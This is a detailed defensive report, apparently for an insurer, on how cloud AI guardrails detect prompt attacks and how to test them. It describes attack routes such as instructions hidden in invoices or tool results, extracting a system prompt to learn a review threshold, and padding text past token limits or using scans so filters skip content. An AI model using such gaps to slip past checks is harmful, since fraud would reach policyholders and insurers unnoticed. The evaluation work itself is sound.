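Microsoft trained and tested its harmful-content filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages, but accuracy and false positive rates may vary. The list applies only to the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's page on prompt attacks has no such list, so an insurer with Dutch policyholders has to ask Microsoft or run its own tests to find out how well attack detection works in Dutch.

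AWS sells two tiers of its filters, Classic and Standard. Classic supports English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes Standard's language support as extensive, and AWS put it at up to 60 languages when it launched the tier. Standard also handles typing errors better and finds harmful content in computer code, including comments and variable names.

Only Standard detects prompt leakage, in which a user tries to get the model to reveal its instructions. If the insurer's instructions to its assistant include the amount above which a person must review a claim, a fraudster who extracts them could avoid review by claiming slightly less.

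To use Standard, the customer has to accept cross-Region inference, which lets AWS send text to another Region (a group of its data centres) for the guardrail to check. When creating the guardrail, the customer chooses a profile that determines which Regions AWS may use. Claims contain medical and bank details, so an insurer that has promised to keep data in one country should check the profile's Regions before choosing the tier.

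The default tier is probably Classic, although AWS's description of the tiers doesn't identify it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), customers must explicitly opt in to cross-Region inference before they can use Standard. Developers can create a guardrail without specifying a tier or cross-Region inference. If they specify neither, they haven't met the requirement for Standard, which leaves Classic. The insurer can confirm the tier in the content filter settings in AWS's console.

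On Google Cloud, the customer has to turn on multi-language detection. The main sample template in Google Cloud's instructions leaves it out, and a separate sample shows how to add it.

An attacker can use any language that the model understands, and current models understand a great many, so it isn't enough to check that a guardrail covers the languages that policyholders use. An insurer that serves only English speakers could still receive an invoice with a hidden instruction in Polish.

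### Long documents and scanned pages

As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud screens up to 65,536 tokens for prompt attacks and harmful content, and up to about 130,000 for sensitive data. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, about four characters each. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, 65,536 tokens is about 87 pages. A plumber's invoice would fit easily within that limit, but the medical file in an injury claim might not.

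These limits have changed a lot. In June 2025, the limit for detecting prompt attacks was 2,000 tokens, which is less than three pages. Google Cloud warned that detection was less accurate for longer texts and that the service returned no error. An attacker could have padded a document with harmless text to exceed the limit, and the application would have received no warning. Google Cloud's limits page from August 2026 listed 10,000 tokens, so an audit from June 2025 would now understate the limit.

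Google's service now returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found" when a filter finds nothing in a text that is over the token limit. If the filter finds something, it reports a match as usual. If the insurer's application blocked documents only when the filter reported a match, it would work in tests with short invoices but then accept every long document in which the filter found nothing, even though the filter had not checked all of it. The application should hold a skipped document until a person has looked at it, or divide it into shorter parts and check each one. Google Cloud sets no token limit when it screens streaming text in real time.

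Google's service skips any file or image larger than 4 MB, and a few pages photographed on a phone can exceed that. It also doesn't screen images embedded in files. A scanned invoice is usually a PDF with a picture of each page and no text, so the filter would probably have no text to check. A model that can read images could still read any instruction an attacker had added to the page. This may be the most serious gap for the insurer, since claimants often photograph or scan their paperwork.

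A similar problem arises if the policyholder sends a message and a photograph of the kitchen floor together. Google Cloud does not support prompts that combine text and images in one request, so the developer would have to submit the message and the photograph for separate checks.

Microsoft's and AWS's pages about filters give no maximum length, but there may still be one. The insurer should look for a separate page of quotas, or ask the vendor what happens to the part of a document beyond any limit.

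### Confirming the settings in the product

A short trial can show whether the default settings work as documented. Microsoft provides a few lines of code that send a prompt that should trigger a filter. If the default guardrail is active, Foundry returns an error or marks the reply as filtered, and identifies the category responsible. The insurer could do the same with one obvious attack typed as a message, one hidden in a text PDF and one in a scanned PDF. Three prompts are enough to reveal a missing tag or a filter that nobody turned on, though they are too few to measure accuracy reliably.

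Someone should also read the application's code. In Foundry, a developer can name a different guardrail in an individual request, and Microsoft applies it instead of the one assigned to the model. If a developer did this to get past a false alarm during testing and forgot to undo it, the settings page would still look correct.

### The claims assistant on default settings

Suppose the insurer has some policyholders who write in Dutch and does as little configuration as possible. In Foundry, it keeps the default guardrail. On Bedrock, it turns the filters on but uses InvokeModel without tags and stays on the Classic tier. On Google Cloud, it copies the main August sample.

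Microsoft's default would check the claim about the burst pipe for a direct prompt attack, and so would Google's filter, though it would flag only high-confidence findings. Bedrock would not check for one at all. These risks would remain:

- **Instructions hidden in the invoice.** Microsoft's default list does not include the document check, and Bedrock's filter skips untagged text. Google's filter reads a text PDF if the application submits it, but probably not a scan.
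- **Instructions hidden in the customer record.** The record arrives as a tool response, and Microsoft's default covers only user input and output. With AWS and Google, the developer has to arrange for a check of the record.
- **A payment to the wrong account.** None of the harm categories covers this, and no default check inspects the payment draft.
- **Personal data in the reply.** Microsoft's check for personal data was off by default in December 2025 and is not on the June 2026 list. In the sample, Google's basic check is on, but it recognises only a few types, such as card numbers and US social security numbers. It would miss a medical history.
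- **False statements about what the policy covers.** Microsoft can compare a reply with its source documents, but this check was off by default in December 2025 and did not work for agents in June 2026. AWS has a similar check, which the customer must configure.
- **Attacks and abuse in Dutch.** Dutch is not among Microsoft's eight tested languages or the three in AWS's Classic tier, and the Google sample leaves multi-language detection off.
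- **An attack spread over several messages.** Google inspects each message separately, and Microsoft's Chat Completions checks cover only the latest one.

The insurer can reduce several of these risks by turning on Microsoft's document check, tagging the policyholder's input on Bedrock or enabling more languages on Google Cloud. Each change should take a developer less than a day. Preventing a payment to the wrong account still requires an access permission, because no setting in the table does this.

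## What tests of ready-made guardrails have found

To learn how often a guardrail's checks work, the insurer needs tests in which someone sends the guardrail prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and counts its mistakes. At least a dozen such tests cover ready-made guardrails, and their results vary widely. AWS's guardrail caught 6% of attacks in one test and 87% in another, so the insurer has to know how a test was made before using its score.

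### Detection at default settings

Sendín ran the test closest to the insurer's situation for ML6 in June 2026. ML6 assembled about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 63% of them harmless, and modelled them on how people use company assistants. Most of the harmful prompts were attacks on the model, and a smaller number were unsafe requests. ML6 sent all the prompts to four services at default or near-default settings.

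| Service | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% |
| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% |

AWS's guardrail let through about 19,900 of the roughly 29,600 harmful prompts. Cisco's caught almost the same share of attacks as Google's but blocked about 3,300 fewer harmless prompts, which makes it the best of the four on this data. Sendín has worked with Cisco, so a buyer should want a second test before relying on the ranking.

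Language may explain part of AWS's result, since the Classic tier, probably the default, does not support Dutch. Sendín doesn't say which tier ML6 used. Language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Dutch is also missing from Microsoft's list of tested languages and Azure caught nearly twice as many attacks. Even if the tier did lower AWS's score, a Dutch insurer that kept the default would have the same problem.

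The exact "near-default" settings are also somewhat uncertain, because AWS and Google document no default thresholds and ML6 presumably had to pick some values itself.

*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, reports very different results from ML6's test. It also used default configurations, with a public set of prompts of which about a third were malicious. AWS's guardrail blocked more malicious prompts than any other, whereas in ML6's test it blocked the fewest. Azure's never flagged a legitimate prompt, but in ML6's test it flagged about one harmless prompt in nine. Wavestone then attacked the AWS, Azure and Google guardrails with an automated tool, and each blocked 95% to 97% of the attempts.

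In Wavestone's test, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt, while LLM Guard, an open-source tool, flagged none. Yet Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, measured a recall of 60% for LLM Guard. A detector that gives every prompt the same result has probably been set up wrongly or needs rules that nobody has written. Missing rules are a likely cause with a toolkit like NeMo Guardrails. Wavestone's scores for these products are therefore weak evidence of how well their detectors work, but they do show that some guardrails are not ready to use as installed.

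### What guardrails wrongly block

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is more informative about false alarms. In early 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three large cloud platforms with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 attacks that had already worked on a language model. It turned on every safety filter at the strictest setting, so the results don't show how the platforms perform with their default settings.

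| Platform | Attacks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review ordinary code. All three platforms blocked at least one harmless request for code review. Few policyholders will send the claims assistant any code, but many will ask it to calculate what they are owed after the deductible.

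Unit 42 also measured how much the model's own safety training contributed. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 attacks by itself. It gave harmful replies to the other 14, and the three platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of them. Fourteen replies are too few to rank the filters, but they suggest that enterprises can't rely on an output filter to catch the model's harmful replies.

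Buyers can't use the study to choose a platform because Unit 42 hid the platforms' names, which it says was for impartiality. Palo Alto Networks also sells AI security products and gains if buyers think the cloud platforms' own filters are inadequate. Platform 1's results are also in doubt. Unit 42 describes "Low" as commonly the strictest setting and gives choosing it as an example of its method, but on AWS "Low" is the most lenient. Unit 42 may well have allowed for this. If it did not, and AWS was among the three platforms, it tested one platform at the most lenient setting instead of the strictest.

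The highest false positive rate for a well-known commercial product comes from *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 detection systems. In its test of jailbreaks, which are direct prompt attacks meant to get past a model's safety training, Lakera Guard at its default setting caught 95.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The researchers have no stake in a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped fund the benchmark. Lakera Guard is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, according to the Agent Security Index, a directory of such tools.

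Many of the harmless prompts in that test, however, were innocent requests that the researchers had put in the form of an attack. Waibl and colleagues label a prompt by what it asks for, so they count blocking these requests as an error. A vendor could reasonably object that these prompts deserve a second look. Honest policyholders rarely write like that, so the insurer should not expect Lakera's product to block four in five of their messages. The product caught 95.6% of the attacks in two sets of prompt-injection tests, with a false positive rate of 14.4%. PIGuard, an openly available detector, caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

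Waibl and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to judge the prompts. On jailbreaks, the median false positive rate was 14.2% for these models and 50.4% for the specialised detectors. The predecessor study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), had concluded that general models consistently do better and that none of five commercial systems was good enough for high-stakes use. In the newer study, however, the best specialised detectors match the best general models on openly harmful requests, and specialised detectors typically answer about five times faster.

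### Subject matter, documents and tool calls

An insurer worries more about fraud and privacy than about hate speech, and test results for one kind of risk may not apply to another. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also called GuardSet-X, tested 19 guardrails on rules from more than 150 real policies in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. Language models wrote the more than 100,000 examples. For each harmful example, the researchers also produced a harmless one on the same topic with the intent reversed, so harmful and harmless examples are harder to tell apart than in most real traffic.

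AWS's guardrail caught 80% of the harmful cybersecurity examples, 53% in finance, 33% in law and 28% in private messaging. Azure Content Safety caught 13% in private messaging and none in finance. It most likely missed the finance examples because it covers only Microsoft's four categories of harmful content, and a request for help with money laundering fits none of them. It could still be very accurate within those categories. IBM's small Granite Guardian model caught 86% of the finance examples, so they can be detected.

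Kang and colleagues also found that a newer version of a guardrail can be worse in some areas. Across four versions of Llama Guard, average performance on Instagram's rules roughly doubled, but the score for hate speech fell between the third version and the fourth. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work, though none of the 19 guardrails tested is Virtue AI's.

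Tests that use prompts typed by users show the insurer little about how well a guardrail would catch tampered invoices. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, by Mozilla.ai, tested open-source detectors on instructions hidden in emails and tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables. PIGuard caught 96% and 94%, which fits its good result in BELLS-O. But Mozilla.ai took its harmless examples from a collection of ordinary prompts, so the test can't show how often PIGuard would flag a clean invoice, which is mostly a table.

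The same test covered tool calls, the point at which the claims assistant drafts a payment. Mozilla.ai gave two adaptable judging models a short set of criteria and asked whether each call was complete, relevant and used a tool that existed. Neither model was reliable, and one gave different answers on identical calls from one run to the next and sometimes gave an explanation that didn't match its own score. The models weren't built to judge tool calls, so the failure is unsurprising, but it suggests that buyers can't rely on a general-purpose judge to check payments without further work. The criteria also didn't cover whether a call was dangerous, so a correctly formed payment to a fraudster would pass.

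### Tests that vendors run or pay for

Independent testers can't always get access to the products. Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, identified 13 tools, nine of them proprietary, but could evaluate only seven because too few proprietary vendors participated. Only four of the nine proprietary tools offered a free trial. Vendors that allow testing may also be more confident in their products, in which case the published results make the market as a whole look better than it is.

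Vendors fill the gap with benchmarks of their own, and three of these compare the vendor's product with AWS's and Microsoft's. Each puts the vendor's own product first:

- GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* gives its own detector a recall of 84.6%. Azure's is second in the ranking with 27.9%. Four of the eight products listed have no scores.
- NeuralTrust reports that its detector caught 92.0% of jailbreaks in July 2026, against 74.1% for AWS at its most sensitive setting and 33.0% for Azure.
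- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, report a recall of 96.5% for DKnownAI Guard, their employer's product, against 95.3% for Lakera, 87.2% for AWS and 83.9% for Azure.

A fourth example is the AI Guardrails Index. Waibl and colleagues point out that its publisher, Guardrails AI, lists its own products at the top of most categories. Guardrails AI's product was the one that flagged every prompt in Wavestone's test.

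The vendors could have won their own tests without cheating, because a vendor trains its detector on the attacks it knows about and probably draws on the same knowledge to write the test. NeuralTrust concedes a "home-field advantage" because it built the prompts around its own categories. Vendors also have little reason to publish tests that they lose.

Some headline results look less favourable in detail. NeuralTrust says it compares products at "matched" false positive rates, but its own detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of the 10,800 harmless prompts (about 250), while AWS's flagged 0.0% (at most five). DKnownAI Guard ranks first for letting harmless prompts through, but it let through only one more than AWS's guardrail, 150 against 149 out of 166.

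Some vendors instead pay a laboratory to test their product. F5 (2026) announced that its AI Guardrails had blocked 98.36% of 19,679 attacks in a test by SecureIQLab, which F5 had hired. The announcement gives no false positive rate, and a guardrail that blocked every message would have scored 100%. F5's product was formerly CalypsoAI, according to the Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. Palit and Woods had earlier measured a recall of only 30% for Calypso's guardrail. The product has probably changed a lot since then, but the two results also come from different tests.

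AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but 88% is a maximum, so the rate in any given test could be much lower.

F5 acknowledges in *Setting the standard* that the industry has no broadly accepted way to test whether these controls work. In March 2026, the testing firm NSS Labs published a proposed framework, supported by F5, AWS and Microsoft, that sets out how to test products but does not score them (Knowles 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). SecureIQLab has designed a 32-scenario comparison that no vendor commissioned, described in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*. Its results would be more useful to the insurer than F5's announcement, provided they include false alarms.

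### Why the same product gets different scores

The table shows recall on attacks, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Test | Share of attacks in the test set | AWS | Azure | Google | Lakera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sendín | 37% | 32.7% (6.9%) | 63.8% (10.9%) | 84.6% (15.5%) | – |
| Palit and Woods | 76% | – | 36.4% (6.6%) | – | 50.1% (5.7%) |
| *Prompt Security Leaderboard* | About 59% | 5.7% (0.3%) | 27.9% (2.4%) | 10.7% (4.7%) | – |
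| NeuralTrust, most sensitive AWS setting | 50% | 74.1% (0.0%) | 33.0% (0.0%) | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 84% | 87.2% (10.2%) | 83.9% (14.5%) | – | 95.3% (12.7%) |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | Varies | – | – | – | 95.3% (81.9%) |

Google's service has the most striking pair of results, 84.6% in ML6's test and 10.7% on GuardionAI's leaderboard. A stricter threshold for flagging is probably not the main cause. It may have contributed, because GuardionAI used medium to medium-high sensitivity and switched on only the filters for attacks. But raising a threshold usually removes a larger share of false alarms than of correct detections, since attacks tend to get higher scores than harmless prompts. That should increase the ratio of recall to false positive rate, yet the ratio was lower on the leaderboard, at 2.3 compared with about 5.5 in ML6's test.

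That points to a difference in the prompts. GuardionAI included attacks that develop over several messages, which Google inspects separately, and automated attacks that change in response to the model's answers. ML6's prompts may have been easier to recognise. The two tests also used different languages, and neither publisher gives enough detail to separate these causes.

Li and colleagues tested Azure and Lakera at unequal thresholds. They counted a prompt as blocked by Azure if Microsoft's content filter gave it any severity above zero, although Microsoft's default starts at medium. For Lakera, they counted only the two highest of five confidence levels. Azure's low threshold would have raised both its recall and its false alarms, but they treat the false alarms as a deficiency of Azure.

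Even testers with no product to sell have to make choices like these, because the products report their findings on different scales. Azure's content service returns a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's returns a whole number from 0 to 3, and Lakera's returns one of five verbal levels. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, converts them all to a scale from 0 to 1. Google's second-highest level becomes 0.66 and Lakera's "likely" becomes 0.50. A tester who counted only scores above 0.5 would therefore include the Google result and exclude the Lakera one solely because of how the scales were converted.

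**Artificial shares of attacks.** Attacks make up between a third and five-sixths of most of these test sets, far more than any insurer receives. This distorts precision and any score based on it. Many tests rank products by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In Palit and Woods's set, 75.8% of the prompts are malicious, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.758, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. That F1 is higher than those of all seven security tools they tested, including Lakera Guard at 0.66. Palit and Woods recognise the problem and warn against relying on a single metric.

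Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a tool sorts correctly, has the same weakness. Azure's accuracy was 50% on the Edinburgh prompts and 77% on an older public set from the company deepset, but its recall was similar on both, at 36% and 39%. Its accuracy was higher on the deepset prompts because most of them are harmless, and Azure's filter usually lets harmless prompts through.

**Overlap with training data.** Palit and Woods suspect that many vendors trained their tools on the deepset prompts, which have been public since 2023. Lakera's results fit this suspicion: on that set, its recall rose from 50% to 71% and its false positive rate fell from 5.7% to 0.7%. But the suspicion remains unproven, because recall fell for LLM Guard and two other tools, and the deepset attacks are simpler, which could also explain Lakera's improvement. The same doubt applies to any benchmark built from public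 data, such as GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which only five of the 40 datasets are new. IBM's models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

New test prompts can also favour one system. Waibl and colleagues had an uncensored version of a Mistral model write some of their prompts, and a small Mistral model then scored highest by a wide margin, catching about 97%. They suspected that it was detecting the related model's writing style. After another model reworded the prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

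Palit and Woods ran their prompts through the guardrails twice, once alone and once with the application's instructions in front. Adding the instructions raised Lakera's recall from 50% to 71% and its false positive rate from 5.7% to 14%. LLM Guard's false positive rate tripled to 36%. The insurer's developers also choose whether to include such instructions, perhaps without noticing, when they decide how much of each prompt to send to the guardrail.

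Fixed test sets also overstate how well a guardrail protects against attackers who adapt to it. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this, and Vissers, in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, reports the same finding from a joint study by several leading AI laboratories.

### What happens when a customer changes the settings

These tests show that guardrails differ widely in how much they catch on their default settings, and that a product's category list can leave out an entire subject. They provide much less evidence on whether the insurer would get better results by tailoring its guardrail, because few of them measure the same product before and after a change.

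The best figures on this come from NeuralTrust, which ran AWS's and Azure's filters at several thresholds on the same prompts. On abusive language, the results were:

| Blocks at | AWS recall | Azure recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low and above | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| Medium and above | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| High only | 42.8% | 3.6% |

Changing Azure's setting one step, from medium (the default) to low, tripled the share of abuse it caught and raised the false positive rate only from 0.0% to 0.1%, so medium looks like the wrong default on these results.

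This evidence alone is not enough reason for the insurer to change Azure's default. NeuralTrust labelled insults as toxic, but Microsoft deliberately rates mild ones as low severity, so the default scored lower for working as intended. There were also almost no false alarms, which suggests that the harmless prompts were easy. Accounts of real accidents would be a harder test, at least for the violence filter.

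Wavestone tested the AWS and Google guardrails at each sensitivity level. As expected, higher levels caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. Even the lowest level stopped most of the attacks.

Both tests changed only one setting and used prompts unrelated to the customer's business. Tailoring the guardrail to the claims assistant would also mean adding denied topics, exempting the insurer's own policy wording and writing rules about other people's claims. Wavestone recommends customising because some attacks got through at every level, but it did not test any custom rules and lists a closer study of their effect as future work.

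## Testing a guardrail on the organisation's own traffic

None of these published tests used a real insurer's traffic, so the insurer needs a test of its own, which it can run in this order:

1. Define the harms that the guardrail should stop.
2. Draw a random sample of real harmless requests.
3. Build a labelled set of harmful requests and documents.
4. Check that both sets cover the users' languages, and add harmless cases that look suspicious.
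5. Put part of the material aside as a held-out set.
6. Run several settings on the rest and compare them.
7. Run the chosen setting once on the held-out set.

### Defining the harms

The definitions should follow the insurer's own rules and include harms outside the vendor's categories, such as a request to see another person's file. For each harm, it helps to write one example that the guardrail should stop and a similar one that it should allow. In a borderline case from Sendín, an insurer's customer writes "My dog broke his leg." The customer may be asking whether their pet insurance covers the treatment, which the assistant should answer. They may also want veterinary advice, which it probably shouldn't give.

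*Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026), a test for the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, set the correct answer for each prompt separately for each vendor, because vendors may reasonably disagree about edge cases. This is fair to the vendors but less useful to a buyer. If the guardrail blocks a question the insurer wants the assistant to answer, the insurer should count that as an error, whatever the vendor intended.

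### Harmless requests

The random sample should cover several weeks, ideally including a busy period such as the days after a storm. An insurer that hasn't launched its assistant can start with emails and web forms. People may write differently to a chatbot, so the insurer should repeat the test once it has real chatbot messages.

A random sample of traffic will contain a few attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 4,200 will include about four. Someone should therefore read each flagged request before counting it as a false positive. Reading the unflagged requests is less urgent, because a few unnoticed attacks would barely change the total number of harmless requests.

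Harmless cases that look suspicious are usually too rare in a random sample to measure, so the insurer should collect them separately. They could include a claimant's angry message containing swear words, a surgeon's description of an injury, a witness statement about an assault, and a policyholder's message that reads "ignore my previous message, I attached the wrong invoice".

Guardrails make many of their mistakes on cases like these. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt attacks. The Granite guardrail flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Expert material can also be wrongly flagged. The filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general exam collection but 26.05% of those in a much harder one. A specialist's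 medical report may likewise cause more false alarms than a policyholder's account of the same injury.

Real examples make better tests than invented ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to their detectors' training data. The detectors then almost stopped flagging the researchers' own curated test prompts, but still flagged many harmless prompts from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of these public prompts, all of which touched on security. An insurer could similarly adjust a guardrail until it allows invented messages from angry claimants, and find that it still blocks real ones.

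The suspicious-looking cases need their own false positive rate, because mixing them into the random sample would make the overall rate too high. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that search records of an agent's tool calls for signs of an attack. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records and 38.7% of difficult harmless ones. If 2% of all records came from attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if the harmless records were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult. An insurer that knows roughly what share of its traffic is difficult can combine the two false positive rates. With 5% difficult requests, this detector's overall rate would be 0.95 × 11.8% + 0.05 × 38.7%, or about 13.1%.

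### Attacks in messages, documents and tool results

The harmful set should include direct prompt attacks, instructions hidden in invoices and records, and requests for other people's data. The organisation should measure recall separately for each kind. Wang and colleagues sent 203 prompt-injection samples to guardrails designed to stop jailbreaks and found that the guardrails' ability to filter them was modest at best.

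Attacks should appear in each language that policyholders use and in a few that they don't. Translating the same attacks into every language makes it easier to tell whether the language or the attack caused a miss.

For tool results, the insurer could copy a method from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026). Liu took tasks from two public tests of agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu first ran those calls without a language model. The results were certain to be harmless, because nobody had planted anything in the data. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that changed as harmful. Searching the results for the attack's wording would have been less reliable, because AgentDojo breaks long text across lines when it formats a result.

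The insurer could do this with a copy of its claims system. Developers would replay a few hundred old claims and record what each tool returns. They would then add an instruction to some of the invoices, or to a free-text field of the customer record, and replay the same claims.

A guardrail's false alarm rate on ordinary text doesn't predict its rate on tool results, so it is worth testing tool results separately. One open detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails in Liu's test, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Formatting can also affect false alarms. PIGuard, which did well in earlier tests, flagged 20.0% of one set of harmless tool results, but 6.7% after Liu removed the field names, with almost no change in the share of attacks it caught. The test should therefore use text in exactly the format that the application will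 send to the guardrail.

An attacker can also change things other than the instruction itself, such as the length of the text around it. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text containing each attack, the recall of one of their detectors fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent, and their detectors are simpler than most commercial products. But including some long invoices as well as short ones in the test takes little extra work.

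### How many examples the test needs

If a guardrail stops all 300 attacks in a test, the insurer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of attacks like them. A guardrail that missed exactly 1% would stop all 300 only about 4.9% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. For other sample sizes, if the guardrail misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks.

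The calculation assumes 300 separate attacks. If the insurer tests 300 rewordings of ten attacks, it may learn little more than it would from the ten originals, and catching all ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

The number of harmless requests depends on how precisely the insurer wants to know the false positive rate. For an expected rate p and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

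number of requests ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

To estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points, the insurer needs 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.003², or about 4,200 harmless requests. The same precision for Dutch and English separately requires about 4,200 in each language. With only 400 Dutch requests, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself.

Smaller tests can still reveal large differences. Kumar used 400 prompts for each task, about half of them harmless, and calculated a margin of three to five points on accuracy. The margin is wider for any subset of the prompts. Only 32 prompts hid instructions in structured data, so even a guardrail that caught all 32 might miss about 9% of such attacks. One product, Pangea, had 99% recall and 75% precision on the prompt-attack task. This implies that it flagged about 66 of the 200 harmless prompts,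 a false positive rate of 33% with a margin of about 6.5 points.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The insurer has to recalculate precision for its own base rate, b. With recall r and false positive rate f, the earlier formula becomes:

precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose the claims assistant receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its guardrail performs as well as the best one in ML6's Dutch test, with a recall of 84.3% and a false positive rate of 8.9%. The guardrail catches about 84 attacks and misses 16. It also flags about 8,891 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Of the 8,975 flagged requests, only about 0.9% are attacks, which is the guardrail's precision. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 300 hours.

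At other base rates, the same guardrail would perform as follows:

| Share of requests that are attacks | Precision | Flagged requests per attack caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37% (as in ML6's test) | 85% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 51% | 2 |
| 1% | 8.7% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 106 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 1,057 |

If one request in 1,000 is an attack and recall stays the same, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real. Few of the products in the published tests come close to that rate while catching most attacks.

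Researchers sometimes calculate precision for a base rate that is still too high. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, reports a precision of about 60% for one monitor. It describes its base rate as realistic, but 8.1% of its cases are harmful. If 0.1% were harmful, that monitor's precision would be about 1.7%. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were harmful, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

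The insurer won't know its true base rate. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious texts, which are typical of instructions hidden in documents, approached 1% of the prompts Check Point observed in May 2026. But some or even all of these detections could be false positives, because a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 1% of prompts even if nobody attacked. It makes sense to do the calculation for several base rates, perhaps from 0.01% to 1%, and see whether the decision changes.

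### Choosing between two settings

A stricter setting is worth choosing if:

b × (gain in recall) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − b) × (rise in false positive rate) × (cost of a false block)

The left side is the average loss that the stricter setting prevents per request, and the right side is the average harm it adds.

For example, a lenient setting might have a recall of 32.7% and a false positive rate of 6.9%, and a strict one 84.6% and 15.5%. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, the strict setting catches about 52 more attacks per 100,000 requests and blocks about 8,591 more harmless requests. That is about 166 extra false blocks for each extra attack caught, so the strict setting is better only if a missed attack does more than about 166 times as much harm as a false block. These rates come from two different products, AWS's and Google's guardrails in ML6's test, so they only illustrate the rule.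 The insurer should use the rates it measures for its own settings.

If a false block costs €10 in staff time and annoyance, a miss would have to cost more than about €1,660 for the guardrail to break even. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio of the two costs falls to about 16, and the break-even cost of a miss falls to €164. If an insurer's estimate of its base rate could be off by a factor of ten, its estimate of the break-even cost could be off by about as much.

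The cost of a miss is the average loss across all the attacks that get past the guardrail, including the many that will fail anyway. In Unit 42's test, the model itself refused 109 of 123 attacks. If the claims assistant refused the same share and each successful attack led to a fraudulent payment of €5,000, the average miss would cost about €570. Access permissions would reduce it further. The cost of a false block is easy to underestimate. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for a local language setting, reports from experience that false positives raise maintenance costs as well as annoying users.

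The insurer may also be able to set a threshold directly from the two costs. If a score is the true probability that an item is harmful, the cheapest threshold is:

threshold = cost of a false block ÷ (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this to security alerts. When a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09.

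But the formula assumes that a guardrail's score is a true probability, and it may not be. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which uses the same formula for documents that an assistant retrieves, identifies this as the assumption that fails in practice, because developers calibrate the score at one base rate and use it at another. Suppose a score of 0.62 meant a 62% chance of an attack in a test set that was half attacks. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 requests, the same score would mean only about a 0.16% chance. For most ready-made guardrails, it is safer to measure recall and false positives at each setting and apply the first rule.

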